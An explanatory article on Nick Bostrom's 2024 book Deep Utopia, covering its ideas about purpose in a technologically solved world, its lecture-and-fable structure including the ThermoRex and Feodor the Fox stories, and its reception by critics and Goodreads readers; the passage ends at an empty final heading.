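# Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia: its form, its fables and how it was received

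## What is Deep Utopia about, and how is it built?

*Deep Utopia: Life and Meaning in a Solved World* (2024) is a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what would give human life a purpose if technology had solved every practical problem. Bostrom was the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, which closed in April 2024. In his previous book, the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), he examined what could happen if the development of artificial intelligence (AI) goes wrong. In *Deep Utopia* he supposes that people build machines far cleverer than themselves, do so safely and use them well, and he asks how people would then spend their time.

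Ideapress Publishing released *Deep Utopia* on 27 March 2024. Simon & Schuster, the distributor, lists the e-book at 536 pages. Bostrom has since announced a second English printing, an audiobook and a Chinese translation. He told Kirkus Reviews, an American book-review magazine, that he worked on the book for six years and had not intended to write a full book when he started.

*Deep Utopia* is mostly analytic philosophy, but a fictional lecturer delivers it within a story that has its own characters, and he assigns his audience more stories to read at home. This mix helps explain why prize juries have classified the book differently. The awards Bostrom lists on his website include one from American Book Fest for cross-genre non-fiction and one from PenCraft for fiction, in the category "Intrigue".

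### The solved world and its vocabulary

Bostrom starts from what he calls a *solved world*, in which people have dealt with all practical, scientific and political problems. He does not argue that such a world is coming, and the book sets aside the obstacles to reaching it. He named these in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), an episode of Spencer Greenberg's podcast: getting AI systems to do what their makers want, keeping people from using them for war and oppression, and treating digital minds decently if some of them turn out to matter morally. He told Greenberg that most effort should go into getting there safely, but that somebody should at some point ask what happens next.

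People in a solved world can still want more than they have. Bostrom's example is two billionaires who each want the largest yacht on Earth. No amount of economic growth can satisfy both. But people could no longer get ahead by working, because machines would do nearly any job better and more cheaply.

*Technological maturity* is the state in which a civilisation has developed nearly every technology that is physically possible. Calum Chace, a reviewer who otherwise enjoyed the book, found this premise implausible. He argued that every solved problem so far has uncovered new ones, and he expects that to continue. If he is right, nobody will ever live in a solved world. That would weaken one of Bostrom's two reasons for taking up the subject, which is that humanity may soon have to choose what kind of future it wants. Bostrom's other reason would hold even if deep utopia never came about.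 He compares the idea to a "philosophical particle accelerator". Just as a physicist creates extreme conditions to find out what matter consists of, a philosopher can imagine extreme conditions to find out what people value and why.

At technological maturity the world would be *post-instrumental*, meaning that nobody would need to make an effort for any practical purpose. Explaining to Clearer Thinking why this might be a loss, Bostrom compared practical necessities to an insect's hard outer shell, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape. All humans so far have had to do things like earn the rent and brush their teeth, and it is unclear what would give a life structure without such necessities. On the launch version of his web page for the book, Bostrom made the same point with a greyhound that finally catches the mechanical lure and has never considered what to do with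 it.

The most extreme condition in the book is the *plastic* utopia. Older utopias promised enough food, less work and a fairer share for everyone. In a plastic utopia people can also remake themselves. Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive*, describes inhabitants who alter their bodies, moods, mental powers and desires with a thought or a pill. Anyone who felt useless could edit the feeling away, but Bostrom thinks this solves only half the problem. His example is Peer, a character from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), who has rewired his own brain so that carving chair legs thrills him and has carved hundreds of thousands of them. Peer is never bored, but as Chace summarises the point, his life is still boring, and changing how he feels about it won't change that.

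Bostrom's main distinction is between two ways people could become redundant. *Shallow redundancy* is the loss of paid work to machines, while leisure and private pursuits still have a point. In a review of the book, Matthew Hammerton (2024) reports that Bostrom treats this as the easier problem and answers it in the third chapter. Societies would need a leisure culture, with education that prepares people to enjoy art, sport, nature, conversation and games instead of training them for jobs.

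*Deep redundancy* is the loss of a practical reason for almost any activity, including those a leisure culture would rely on. An early retiree might spend the mornings running and enjoy some of it, but a good part of the reason is to be fit. Bostrom imagines tiny robots that condition the body overnight, leaving the runner as fit as any amount of training could. Enjoyment remains a reason to run, but in a plastic utopia that too is available without running. Bostrom applies similar tests to shopping, gardening and learning, and finds that each depends on some useful result more than people tend to suppose.

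Parenting is the hardest case, because few people think of it as a means to anything. Bostrom imagines an AI nanny that is better than any human parent at every part of the work, down to having the right flaws. Any hour of care the parents insist on providing themselves is then worse for the child, so what Bostrom calls "D.I.Y. parenting" always does some harm. Chace adds another point from the book, that raising children could fill only a small part of a very long life. But in Johnathan Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom called relationships one of the likelier places for purpose to survive. He said that even if a robot replaced a mother so perfectly that nobody noticed, something would be lost, because the bond between that particular mother and child would have ended. Deep redundancy removes the practical reasons for an activity, and most of the book is about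 whether the other reasons are enough to live on.

Another recurring term is *artificial purpose*, meaning a goal that someone adopts or sets up in order to have something to strive for. Bostrom's usual example is golf. Players have no outside need for the ball to be in the hole, and if they did, they could carry it there by hand. The game works because the goal includes getting the ball there with a golf club. People in a solved world could do the same on a larger scale by making "without help from the machines" part of whatever goal they chose.

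### The layers of the book

The e-book library Perlego lists the contents of *Deep Utopia* (2024) as a preface, six chapters named Monday to Saturday, and endnotes. Each chapter covers one day in a week of public lectures.

The lecturer is also named Nick Bostrom, but he is older and more curmudgeonly than the author, who told Kirkus Reviews that the lecturer had "turned out to be a somewhat ridiculous character". He delivers most of the philosophy as if talking to a room, so he can digress, joke or leave a question open in a way that would look careless in a monograph.

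Students interrupt the lectures with questions and objections. *Book Review*, on the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that Bostrom sometimes gives a student the objection he wants to raise against himself. Some people at the lectures seem to be philosophers in disguise. The reviewer recognised David Pearce, who wants to abolish suffering through technology, and "Nospmit", whose name is Timpson spelled backwards. The Spectator's reviewer compared these exchanges with the dialogues of Plato and Xenophon, in which a sage typically out-argues whoever speaks to him, and found Bostrom's lecturer unusually generous to his juniors.

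When a topic needs more detail than fits in a lecture, the lecturer distributes a handout, printed as a separate box. One five-page handout, with its own footnotes, covers learning by brain editing. It is part of the argument about deep redundancy. If a machine could write French or carpentry straight into the brain, study would lose its practical point, just as exercise does. In his interview with Bi, Bostrom explained what this would require. The machine would have to read the current settings of a person's synapses (the connections between nerve cells), perhaps trillions of them, and interpret what they encode. It would then have to find a way to add the new knowledge without damaging the old or altering the person's character, and finally make all the physical changes. Bostrom thinks this would take a mature superintelligence. Until one exists, he told Bi, the best way to change one's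 own brain is still to read, think and talk.

The lecturer also assigns readings as homework. These are self-contained pieces of fiction that Bostrom wrote for the book, mainly a series of letters from a fox called Feodor and a tale about a space heater that inherits a fortune. The letters take up about fifty pages, spread over several chapters.

The frame story follows three friends, Kelvin, Tessius and Firafix. They gatecrash the lectures, as Hammerton puts it, more exactly than the reviewers who call them students. In Summarist's *Saturday*, one of a set of online chapter summaries, the doorkeepers ask for student cards on the last day. The friends have none, but they get to listen from backstage because Tessius once worked as a stagehand. After lectures they like to go to the public baths, where they argue about what they have heard and about the readings. Their conversations open and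 close many of the chapters. At one point they discuss whether they might be characters in a book, which reminded Chace of Jostein Gaarder's novel *Sophie's World* (1991). The question suits Bostrom, who is well known for arguing that people should take seriously the possibility that they live in a computer simulation.

### Tuesday, from beginning to end

A single chapter shows how the parts work together. The order of events below comes from Summarist's *Monday* and *Tuesday*. Both look machine-written, so their order of topics is probably more reliable than their paraphrases.

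On Monday, Firafix and Tessius come across a lecture called "The Problem of Utopia" after Kelvin postpones their trip to the hot springs until after dinner. The lecturer discusses the economist John Maynard Keynes's prediction that within a century people would be four to eight times richer and would hardly need to work. People did become richer, but Bostrom estimated on the Clearer Thinking podcast that they work only about a quarter less, having spent most of the gain on consumption. After the lecture, the lecturer tells the two friends that they may keep coming, although neither has registered.

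The frame story rarely has more plot than it does at the start of Tuesday, in a section called "A stay of exequies" ("exequies" is an old word for funeral rites). Firafix and Tessius run into Kelvin, whom they expected to be at a funeral. The family has postponed it because of a problem with the hearse, so Kelvin is free to join them.

After a recap, the lecture takes up the puzzle that Keynes left behind. Perhaps people will never stop working, because they will always want something new, such as biological enhancements, grand projects or a higher rank than their neighbours. The lecturer then turns to "Our cosmic endowment" and argues that growth cannot go on for ever, because even a civilisation that spreads through space can reach only finite resources.

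He then describes technological maturity, with examples ranging from advanced AI to medicine that has eliminated disease, and considers what might still keep a civilisation from reaching utopia. It might fail to coordinate, since inventions that could help people govern themselves peacefully could also divide them. It might hold back out of prudence, because some technologies could destroy it. It might also face what the lecturer calls axiological barriers, or barriers of value, because some things it could do may be wrong.

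The lecture ends with jobs that machines might be unable to take over. Chace explains that customers may want certain services from someone who is conscious or has moral standing, not from a machine that only performs the same movements. In the interview with Bi, Bostrom gave the examples of priests, prostitutes and politicians. But people could lose even these jobs if engineers build machines that have both consciousness and moral standing. The chapter then returns to the three friends, who discuss the lecture.

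Tuesday's lecture prepares for the rest of the week by countering the reasons for thinking that people will always have jobs to do, which leaves shallow redundancy as a real possibility. No one mentions the friends having jobs, and they spend the day meeting, listening and talking.

### The lecture hall

The lectures go wrong in ordinary ways. University deans introduce the speaker at preposterous length, and about twice, other people arrive who have booked the same auditorium. A fire alarm goes off, and another time the lights go out. The audience keeps growing until it spills out of the door on Saturday, and a dean cuts the final lecture short. Kirkus Reviews suggested that anyone who knows academic bureaucracy would laugh out loud, and Bostrom replied that they might also find it "depressingly familiar".

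The university has also sold the naming rights to its hall, and the name changes. Reviewers disagree about the buyers. Kirkus Reviews mentions the tobacco company Philip Morris and the oil company Exxon. Astral Codex Ten lists Philip Morris, Exxon and Enron, in that order; Enron was an energy trader that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. But in Summarist's outline, the friends find the lecturer in the Enron Auditorium on the first day. Arena Magazine places the Saturday lecture in a newly opened "FTX Theatre", named after the cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022.

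These reports, except for Astral Codex Ten's order, fit together if the hall is named after Enron at the start of the week and then after the tobacco and oil companies, and the last lecture moves to a new FTX building. There is some reason to doubt Astral Codex Ten's account anyway, because its reviewer wonders whether the sponsors' names are a veiled allusion to FTX, although the book includes an FTX Theatre. Enron's place at the start is likely but not certain, since it rests on a machine-generated summary. In any order, the joke is that lectures about a world where humanity has solved its problems are given under the names of companies that caused many of them.

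### Why Bostrom wrote it this way

Bostrom has given reasons for the book's form, but he has also described it as something that happened to him. He told Kirkus Reviews that the book "kind of forced itself to be written" and compared writing it to clinging to a wild animal as it runs.

The fiction puts some distance between Bostrom and his ideas and lets him attack them from different sides. A student can object in the middle of an argument, the friends can be unimpressed by it in the evening, and a fable can take up the same subject without arguing. The distance is smaller than it looks, though, because when Bostrom speaks for himself in interviews, he uses the lecturer's concepts and reaches similar conclusions. The lecturer mainly lets him be tentative and look foolish.

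Bostrom used humour to draw readers into difficult material. He told Kirkus Reviews that he "didn't dumb anything down" and that the jokes were meant to lower people's resistance and convey a playful, generous spirit. He had tried stand-up comedy as a student in London. The lecturer in *Deep Utopia* is a caricatured self-portrait. In Max Raskin's *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, while discussing comedy rather than this book, Bostrom spoke of looking at oneself through the eyes of somebody doing a caricature.

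His most ambitious reason is the effect he wants the book to have on its readers. He told Clearer Thinking that it does not consist of a thesis and an argument for it, and that he "designed [it] to be an experience". That experience serves what he called the book's secret purpose. If things go well, some group of people, perhaps in an AI company or a government, perhaps in a deliberation that involves all of humanity, will have to decide what sort of future to aim for. Bostrom suspects that their answer will depend heavily on their mood when they approach the question. He would like them to have read something beforehand that supplies the right concepts and also leaves them curious, benevolent and open-minded. He evidently doubted that an ordinary treatise could do much about their mood, even though it could supply the concepts.

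The three friends in the frame story spend their days at lectures, at a hot spring and at a party, discussing large questions they have no practical need to settle. Bostrom told Kirkus Reviews that this is roughly how he might want to live in a world without work, and called it "a fragment of utopia". He also hopes readers will take the book as a love letter to academia.

Bostrom had written philosophical fiction before. In "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant", a king, his subjects and expert dragonologists respond to a dragon that eats thousands of people a day. The dragon stands for ageing and death, and the moral is that people should fight them. In *Letter from Utopia*, an inhabitant of a wonderful future writes to a present-day human, calls the human body a "deathtrap" and urges the reader to bring that future about through technology, beginning with a longer and safer life. Both pieces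 clearly recommend a course of action. Bostrom told Greenberg that he was not trying to sell anybody a utopia with *Deep Utopia*, and its stories are much harder to translate into advice.

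## What happens in the fables, and what are they for?

The lecturer's homework consists mainly of two fables. In the letters of Feodor the Fox, animals who own almost nothing try to improve life in their forest. The other fable is about trustees who use an enormous fortune to try to make life better for a space heater. Hammerton calls the assigned readings "often allegorical" but doesn't say what they are allegories of, and Bostrom doesn't explain either fable in his interview with Kirkus Reviews. Readers have had to interpret the fables themselves, and they disagree most about the one with the fox.

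### The letters of Feodor the Fox

Feodor writes to his uncle, Pasternaught, from a world of animals. Brian Clegg (2024), in his review *Deep Utopia – Nick Bostrom*, describes the letters as "pseudo-ancient". Chace places the animals in a state of nature, with farming still ahead of them. Feodor's style is much too grand for these surroundings. He writes like someone with a long education, and he knows how to collect data and test an idea by experiment. (Chace is also the authority for the names of the uncle and the pig. He writes "Feodore" where other reviewers have "Feodor", so the spelling of those two names is a little uncertain.)

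Feodor wants to make the world a better place but isn't sure how. A pig called Pignolius becomes his friend and mentor, and other animals join them. According to Arena Magazine, they decide to abolish all suffering in the forest. Their scheme, which Astral Codex Ten calls interesting, fails. One of their accomplices concludes that he has a moral duty to impregnate as many fertile females as possible.

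Astral Codex Ten describes this plot as a scheme that goes nowhere, Chace as the first steps towards an agricultural revolution, and Arena Magazine as a failed campaign against suffering. These descriptions are compatible, because the animals want to reduce suffering, are tentatively working towards agriculture as the means, and fail. Goodreads reviewer benny b. (2025) points to a likely obstacle, writing that the fox and the pig try to thwart Malthus and establish utopia, but fail. Thomas Malthus was the English economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow the food supply.

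The failure is the part with the most support, since three of the four accounts report it. The fourth, Chace's, describes the animals only as on the way to farming. Food apparently plays some part in the story too, since Seth Benzell, another Goodreads reviewer, ends by wondering whether foxes really eat carrots.

### What the fox adds to the lectures

The lecturer discusses Malthus early in the week. Jacob Williams reproduces the main argument in a Goodreads review that quotes the book at length. Because nothing travels faster than light, the territory open to a civilisation spreading through space can grow no faster than roughly the cube of the time it has been travelling. A population can grow exponentially, by repeated doubling. Settlers who travel for a hundred times as long reach about a million times the volume, while a hundred doublings multiply their number by more than 10<sup>30</sup>.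 Bostrom concludes that people will eventually live at subsistence level unless they control population growth globally.

Williams also quotes an argument about granaries, which is closer to Feodor's situation. It assumes that individuals die when their fortunes fall below some minimum. If fortunes swing sharply, only those who are usually well above the minimum survive long enough to have young, so most days are fairly comfortable. A granary smooths out the swings by saving the surplus of good times for bad ones. Individuals can then survive with lower average fortunes, so more of them do, and the population grows while average well-being falls. Bostrom suggests this as one possible reason why early farmers had worse lives than the hunter-gatherers before them. By the same reasoning, if the animals had invented agriculture, their population might have grown without their misery being reduced.

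The amorous accomplice fits here as well. In a forest with a limited food supply, his plan would use up any surplus the others created. He may also be a joke at Bostrom's own expense. Arena Magazine recalls Bostrom's earlier argument that every second of delay in colonising space amounts to losing 10<sup>29</sup> human lives. An animal who counted unborn lives that way and ignored the food supply could easily arrive at the accomplice's idea of duty. No reviewer makes this connection, and Bostrom may not have intended it.

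Benzell reads the letters differently and calls Feodor an "EA-Fox trying to save his forest". EA is effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. Feodor uses data and experiments as they do, but these don't save him. On this reading, the fable is about how hard it is to do good even with the best intentions and a sound method.

The forest can also be read as the reverse of a solved world, since Feodor sees plenty that needs doing but has no means of doing it, while utopians have to look for something worth doing. This is an inference from the book, not something Bostrom has said. In a passage from Friday that another Goodreads reader copied out, the lecturer says he spends little time on suffering because his subject is utopia, but that reducing it should still be among the most important aims in any real decision about the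 future. The fox's letters bring some of that missing suffering back into the book.

Although the animals' aim of ending suffering in a forest may be comic, there is some evidence that Bostrom takes it seriously and holds a similar aim himself. In a footnote quoted on Goodreads, he imagines advanced visitors to Earth who want to preserve human society in its "natural splendor", including its killers and death squads. He calls this attitude appallingly callous, and he is plainly thinking of people who feel the same way about predators in the wild. In the lectures he also mentions hospital rooms for wild animals as something a very rich person might keep working to pay for.

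Chace's description also suggests reading the letters as a picture of progress at its beginning. Feodor cannot know what a few clumsy experiments may lead to, but human readers know what followed from their own ancestors' attempts at farming. That knowledge makes the failure more hopeful, although the granary argument is a reason not to assume that each step made life better.

The Malthusian reading explains more than the others, because it connects the goal, the farming, the accomplice and the failure, and because the lecturer discusses the same ideas. It also helps explain why Astral Codex Ten found only "the vaguest of connections" between the letters and the main text. Population growth is an obstacle on the way to utopia, but most of the lectures are about what people would do after reaching it.

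### The Exaltation of ThermoRex

The second fable starts late in the book, around page 366, and its plot is much clearer. Heißerhof, his country's leading industrialist, has a reputation as a misanthrope. He leaves his whole fortune to a foundation for the benefit of a portable electric room heater, known by its brand name, ThermoRex. He had often said that the heater did more for his welfare and comfort than any human companion.

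The trustees now have hundreds of billions of dollars to spend on a heater that has no preferences. They could keep it clean and in good repair, but that would use hardly any of the money, and it is doubtful whether the heater would benefit, since it is the person in the room who is better off when the heater works.

The trustees add an AI to ThermoRex so that there is somebody to benefit. ThermoRex begins to speak and becomes an international celebrity. Its intelligence increases in stages until it is superintelligent and, in Astral Codex Ten's words, "maybe even divine". It does not use its powers to interfere in human life.

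At the end, a character who seems to speak for Bostrom raises a hypothetical case in which the heater, having only just received its AI, refuses to go any further and asks the trustees to disconnect the AI so that it can remain a space heater. Would it be right for them to agree? Would it be right to refuse?

The original heater had no wishes, so agreeing would not be the simple act of respect it appears to be. The request would come from the new mind, and granting it would destroy the only being that had ever wanted anything. The trustees would also be back where they started, with a fortune and nobody to spend it on.

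If the trustees refused, they would be forcing an improvement on someone who had said no. The superintelligent ThermoRex might thank them later, but that would not settle the matter, because altering a mind can also make it approve of the alteration. Peer, the carver of chair legs, is likewise delighted with his new self. ThermoRex's early refusal is no more reliable as a guide, since the trustees' engineers built the mind that would be refusing.

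In detailed notes on the book, the Goodreads reviewer James compares the story to the problem of working out a sheep's "coherent extrapolated volition", the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and thought better. It is hard to say what a sheep would want if it were much wiser, but a sheep at least has wants to start from. ThermoRex, the heater, had none until somebody gave it some, and James calls its case an even stronger version of the problem.

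James also reports the lectures' point that people may remain more fully themselves if they are enhanced gradually. This could support the view that ThermoRex remains the same individual in the later part of its rise, when each mind grows out of the one before. It doesn't support that view for the first step, when an appliance with no mind becomes a machine with one. A strict trustee could object that the foundation stopped benefiting Heißerhof's heater at that moment and started benefiting someone else in the same casing.

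The fable connects to the lectures' discussion of a plastic utopia, where the more thoroughly people remade themselves, the harder it would be to say that the change had benefited those who agreed to it. They would have one great advantage over the heater, since they would begin with preferences and a life of their own. But like the heater, they would find it hard to judge the offer beforehand, because only the transformed being would know what the new life was like.

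Bostrom's earlier work suggests how he might argue against staying the same. He and the philosopher Toby Ord devised the reversal test for people who think it would be bad to increase some human quality, such as intelligence. The test is to ask them whether it would be good to reduce it. If they say no, they should explain why the present level happens to be the best one. Few people would advise a happy superintelligence to become a space heater, so ThermoRex's refusal could be mere attachment to the way things are. But the test is a way of checking the reasons for a preference, and doesn't justify trustees in overriding one.

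In *Letter from Utopia*, Bostrom had a transformed being urge humans to follow it. In ThermoRex he imagines a being that might decline, and he takes its refusal seriously enough to end the story there. The fable also works with the roles changed, because if machines become far more capable than people, humans will be in the heater's position, as simple creatures who were once useful and whose future depends on what their guardians think is good for them.

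### The missing story about utopia

Astral Codex Ten's main literary complaint is that none of the book's stories, including these fables, take place in utopia. Much of Bostrom's argument is about whether life there could satisfy people who want more than pleasure, such as drama or the chance of failure. The reviewer would forgive most philosophers for only analyzing this question, but he is less forgiving of Bostrom, who had shown that he could write fiction but wrote it about a fox and a heater instead.

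The reviewer thinks a story would be a fair test of the whole idea, because it would force the writer to imagine utopia in detail. A novelist couldn't just list sport, community and ritual as things that might give life a point, as a philosopher can, but would have to put them into the same day and show how they affect one another in a world without limitations. Even after finishing the book, the reviewer doubts that he could write such a story and have outsiders recognise the life in it as happy and meaningful. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, similarly finds that Bostrom does not overcome the usual impression that compelling utopias are hard to imagine.

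Bostrom comes closest to an answer when he tells Kirkus Reviews that one could almost see the three friends' week as "a fragment of utopia". Astral Codex Ten also allows that one of the stories might secretly take place in utopia. The friends have a good life, and it sustains several hundred pages of the book. But their world is far from solved. It still has funerals, the hearse breaks down, and the friends have to attend lectures to learn what the lecturer knows. Their week makes a good case for a leisure culture, but it doesn't test whether people could live well under deep redundancy.

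In Arena Magazine, Ginevra Davis offers a defence on different grounds. She reports Bostrom's admission that a world like this would break every convention of storytelling. She thinks he often settles for evoking the feeling of a life without want or suspense, partly through the slow succession of days in the chapter titles. The ThermoRex story supports her point. By the end ThermoRex is rich and superintelligent, the closest thing in the book to an inhabitant of deep utopia, but the trustees' difficulties drive the plot. Iain M. Banks had a similar problem in his Culture novels, which are about a society of almost unlimited plenty. Many of them follow the few citizens who work among less fortunate civilisations.

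This explains why the story would be hard to write, but it only partly answers the objection. A good life can be dull to read about, so a writer's failure to make utopia exciting would not prove that utopia was empty. But a story that did make it exciting would have been good evidence for Bostrom's side, and he did not try to write one.

Bostrom also had material with which to attempt such a story. Astral Codex Ten notes that the book briefly mentions zones where utopia does not operate, so that a climber on Everest could really die. The reviewer imagines a climber in such a zone who falls into a crevasse and calls for rescue after all. The climber's part of the story would not pass the reviewer's test, because the danger exists only where utopia has been switched off. But the people outside the zone are still in utopia, and they have to decide whether to honour the climber's decision that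 morning to risk death or answer the call for help.

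## What did critics and readers make of the style?

Astral Codex Ten was unusual in wanting one more story, set in utopia, since most critics who minded the fiction wanted less of it. Reviewers argued mainly about the book's length, order and fables, and much less about its sentences. Even people who disliked the book as a whole tended to enjoy some of the sentences.

### The sentences and the jokes

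Kirkus Reviews called Bostrom "a marvelously energetic prose stylist" who can make utilitarianism and Malthus thrilling to read about. It particularly liked his jokes that are quiet enough to miss. One of its examples is a solemn warning that abolishing boredom would have an "ethical cost" because people's attitudes ought to match reality, which implies that reality may well be boring.

Astral Codex Ten was more measured. It found much of the book to be typical analytic philosophy, with pages on the difference between "meaning" and "purpose", but added that "when he wants to write well, he writes well". It picked out a passage on whether childhood is the most meaningful part of life, since everything is new then. The lecturer begins by conceding that his lectures cannot compete with the toy xylophone his listeners got when they turned one. A few sentences later he describes adulthood as a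 corridor under fluorescent lights, with bills to pay along the way and the morgue at the end. The change of mood supports an argument that if people miss childhood because somebody was looking after them, their nostalgia is poor evidence that novelty makes a life good.

Chace found *Deep Utopia* easier to read than *Superintelligence*, although he warned that readers may have to look up "modulo" and "simpliciter". He thought the jokes and epigrams were worth the price of the book, and especially liked the lecturer's remark that asking someone for the meaning of life is like asking them to recommend a shoe size. In The Spectator's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (2024), the reviewer gave Bostrom full marks for self-mockery and slapstick, and could not remember an earlier work of philosophy that included a poetry slam.

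The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson published one of the harshest reviews on steve.blog the day the book came out. He called the book a "soporific diatribe of digressions", but he also praised its "lovely turns of phrase" and copied out nearly twenty passages, a few of them only to disagree. One passage, "Wisdom withered on the bough", describes understanding that comes too late in life to be of use.

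Bostrom writes as a caricature of himself, which complicates the less favourable judgements of his prose. Clegg was reminded of a "half-remembered, rather pompous university lecture", and recognised that Bostrom intended this. Peter McCluskey, reviewing the book on his Bayesian Investor blog, thought it starts out addressing a broad audience and then drifts into philosophy so obscure that he wondered whether it was a parody of aimless academic work. He was at least partly right, since The Spectator's reviewer counted both a demanding Oxford lecture and a parody of one among the book's ingredients. But a parody of a dull lecture can also be dull, and readers may not be able to tell it from a real one.

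### Length and order

On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that Bostrom writes "engagingly, though not concisely", and few reviewers would call the book concise. Jurvetson complained that it takes over 500 pages to convey what could be clearer in "well under 50", and looked forward to having a language model compress it. McCluskey expected nearly all readers to find it too long. Hammerton predicted that detractors would call it "bloated" and say that a focused version, without the tangents and "literary pretensions", could be a third of the length, though he only sometimes felt that way himself.

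The fiction can't account for most of the book's length, though it gets much of the blame. Feodor's letters are about a tenth of the book. Without the letters, the heater and the three friends, it would still be a long work of philosophy, and an editor would have to remove much of the lectures to bring it close to a third of its present length.

Jurvetson and McCluskey also disagreed about which parts of the book to leave out. Jurvetson advised readers to skip the first 118 pages, which he considered a preamble that Bostrom repeats elsewhere. McCluskey suggested reading only Tuesday and Wednesday, which he thought contained the most valuable ideas. Going by the page numbers in Jacob Williams's Goodreads review, Tuesday's lecture defines technological maturity on page 62, so Jurvetson's cut would remove much of what McCluskey wanted to keep.

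Some readers who complained about the book's length were probably bothered by not knowing where it was going. Jurvetson found no high-level organisation beyond the days of a rambling lecture course. A Goodreads reader who admires Bostrom gave the "incredibly messy structure" as the main reason for being disappointed, and mentioned the many sub-chapters whose headings do not describe their contents. One such heading is "A stay of exequies". In Arena Magazine, Davis more forgivingly called the book partly a "scratchpad" for Bostrom's new ideas. That description is reasonable, but it is consistent with the complaints about structure, because people don't usually organise a scratchpad for other readers.

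McCluskey called Bostrom "the wrong person to pioneer innovation in writing styles". He thought the ideas deserved a wide audience but that Bostrom had written the core of the book for professional philosophers. Hammerton, a professional philosopher, mostly enjoyed the playfulness and wit.

### The friends, the fox and the heater

Kirkus Reviews praised the prose but found the conversations between Kelvin, Tessius and Firafix "a bit twee". It said they grow tiresome after three pages, which is a problem because they continue to the end of the book. Hammerton thought the same dialogue was sharp. Readers on Goodreads were also split over the question-and-answer format. Ryan, who loved *Superintelligence*, claimed that the format made the text four times as long and impossible to skim, while benny b. thought it suited "this type of exploratory thinking".

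Few critics or readers defend the Feodor the Fox letters. Clegg found them "deeply tedious" and skipped much of them to avoid falling asleep. Jurvetson called the animals "pure filler" and said their episodes ran 20 to 40 pages each, but Astral Codex Ten estimated about fifty pages in total, so the episodes may have felt longer to Jurvetson than they were. A Goodreads reader who would not recommend the book to anyone was "still in the dark" about why it contained a fairytale.

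The Astral Codex Ten reviewer defended the fox's letters, arguing that it is hard to get people to read a philosophy book this long and that the frame story and the "woodland-animal-excursions" are a nice distraction. The distraction only works for readers who find the letters more restful than the philosophy, and Clegg evidently did not.

The ThermoRex fable was much better received. The Spectator's reviewer called it superb, compared it to Voltaire and thought it easily the most polished digression in the book. It was Williams's favorite part, and another Goodreads reader thought it arguably worth the book's price and the effort of reading it. Even Ryan, who thought the book bad in almost every way, made an exception for the fable. Others disagreed, including a reader called Adam, who did "not care about the little heater" and could not see its point.

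The difference probably comes from how Bostrom presents the two fables. ThermoRex has a premise that fits in a sentence, and it ends with a recognisably philosophical question. Bostrom tells Feodor's story in a mock-antique style and in instalments, and readers have to remember the plot through the long stretches of lecture between them. But the praise for ThermoRex isn't quite praise for the book's design. The Spectator's reviewer wanted the tale published separately, as a small book for the Christmas market.

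That reviewer objected that the parts of *Deep Utopia* do not "gel" and that Bostrom had jammed four or five books into one, but did not criticize any single part. The reviewer found the experiment "admirably unique, bonkers and daring" but thought it didn't work. Clegg reached much the same conclusion, calling the book a "magnificent failure" and giving it three stars. He likened it to a cross between Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (which alternates playful dialogues with chapters on logic and the mind) and Galileo's *Two New Sciences*, with a touch of David Foster Wallace's novel *Infinite Jest*. He had not enjoyed reading it, but thought he was glad to have read it.

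Hammerton judged the non-standard approach "a worthwhile but not wholly successful experiment". Astral Codex Ten was more favourable, calling the form a "good (albeit weird) decision". Its reviewer compared *Deep Utopia* with *What We Owe the Future* by William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher made famous by the effective altruism movement. In the reviewer's view, MacAskill responded to fame by writing the sort of book that important people write, while Bostrom decided that he no longer had to pretend to be normal.

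### The press

*The Spectator* seems to be the only large general magazine that reviewed *Deep Utopia* in full. The main academic review is Hammerton's in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, an online philosophy journal. The big newspapers and magazines mostly used the book as an occasion to write about the future of AI.

The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what’s left for humans?* discusses working hours, scarce land and the price of status goods, but does not mention the lectures, the students or the fables. Anthony Cuthbertson's *AI and the meaning of life*, an interview feature for The Independent, explains Bostrom's ideas about purpose and reports the closure of his institute, but does not describe the book's form. Hanson reprints selected passages from what appears to be Peter Coy's column in The New York Times. They cover Bostrom's ideas and his reasons for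 exploring them, but the full column may have said more about the form. Daniel S. Smith's *Nick Bostrom’s Deep Utopia*, a blog post for The Times of Israel, mentions the dialogues in one sentence before moving on to the argument.

People who heard about the book from these articles would have had no reason to expect a story about a fox. The English blurb covers superintelligence and the point of human existence but doesn't mention the lectures or fables. The blurb of the Chinese edition describes both and promotes the animal story as fresh and entertaining. Some English-speaking readers may have disliked the fiction partly because nobody had told them it was there.

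### Ordinary readers

By June 2026, 862 users of the book-review site Goodreads had given *Deep Utopia* an average rating of about 3.6 out of 5.

| Rating | February 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Five stars | 201 | 205 |
| Four stars | 266 | 284 |
| Three stars | 220 | 242 |
| Two stars | 95 | 100 |
| One star | 28 | 31 |
| All ratings | 810 | 862 |

More than half of these readers gave the book four or five stars, and about 15 per cent gave it one or two. So ordinary readers liked it somewhat better than a selection of quotations from their reviews would suggest. The newest ratings were slightly lower. Between February and June the total grew by 52 and the number of five-star ratings by only four, but so few new ratings hardly moved the average.

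Fewer than one in eight of those who rated the book also wrote about it, and the written reviews repeat a few complaints. At least ten readers objected to the length, the repetition or the structure, including some who liked the book. One called it "painfully boring and very badly written". Others enjoyed the humour, and two independently compared the book to *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, as Clegg did, both as a compliment. The reader benny b. was the most enthusiastic about the form. He loved the book, which he found fragmented, almost unfinished and full of symbolism, "almost all" of which escaped him. It reminded him of *The Pale King*, the novel Wallace left incomplete at his death.

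These readers chose the book themselves, and it is hard to say whether that raised or lowered the average rating. People who choose a 500-page book by Bostrom are likelier than most to enjoy it, which should raise the average. But many came because of *Superintelligence* and wanted something similar. Several of the unhappiest reviewers compare the two books, and Hammerton had warned that readers who expected the "power, focus, and impact" of the earlier one would be disappointed. Some of the low ratings may therefore reflect how much *Deep Utopia* differs from *Superintelligence* more than how good it is.

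### Prizes, endorsements and a paid review

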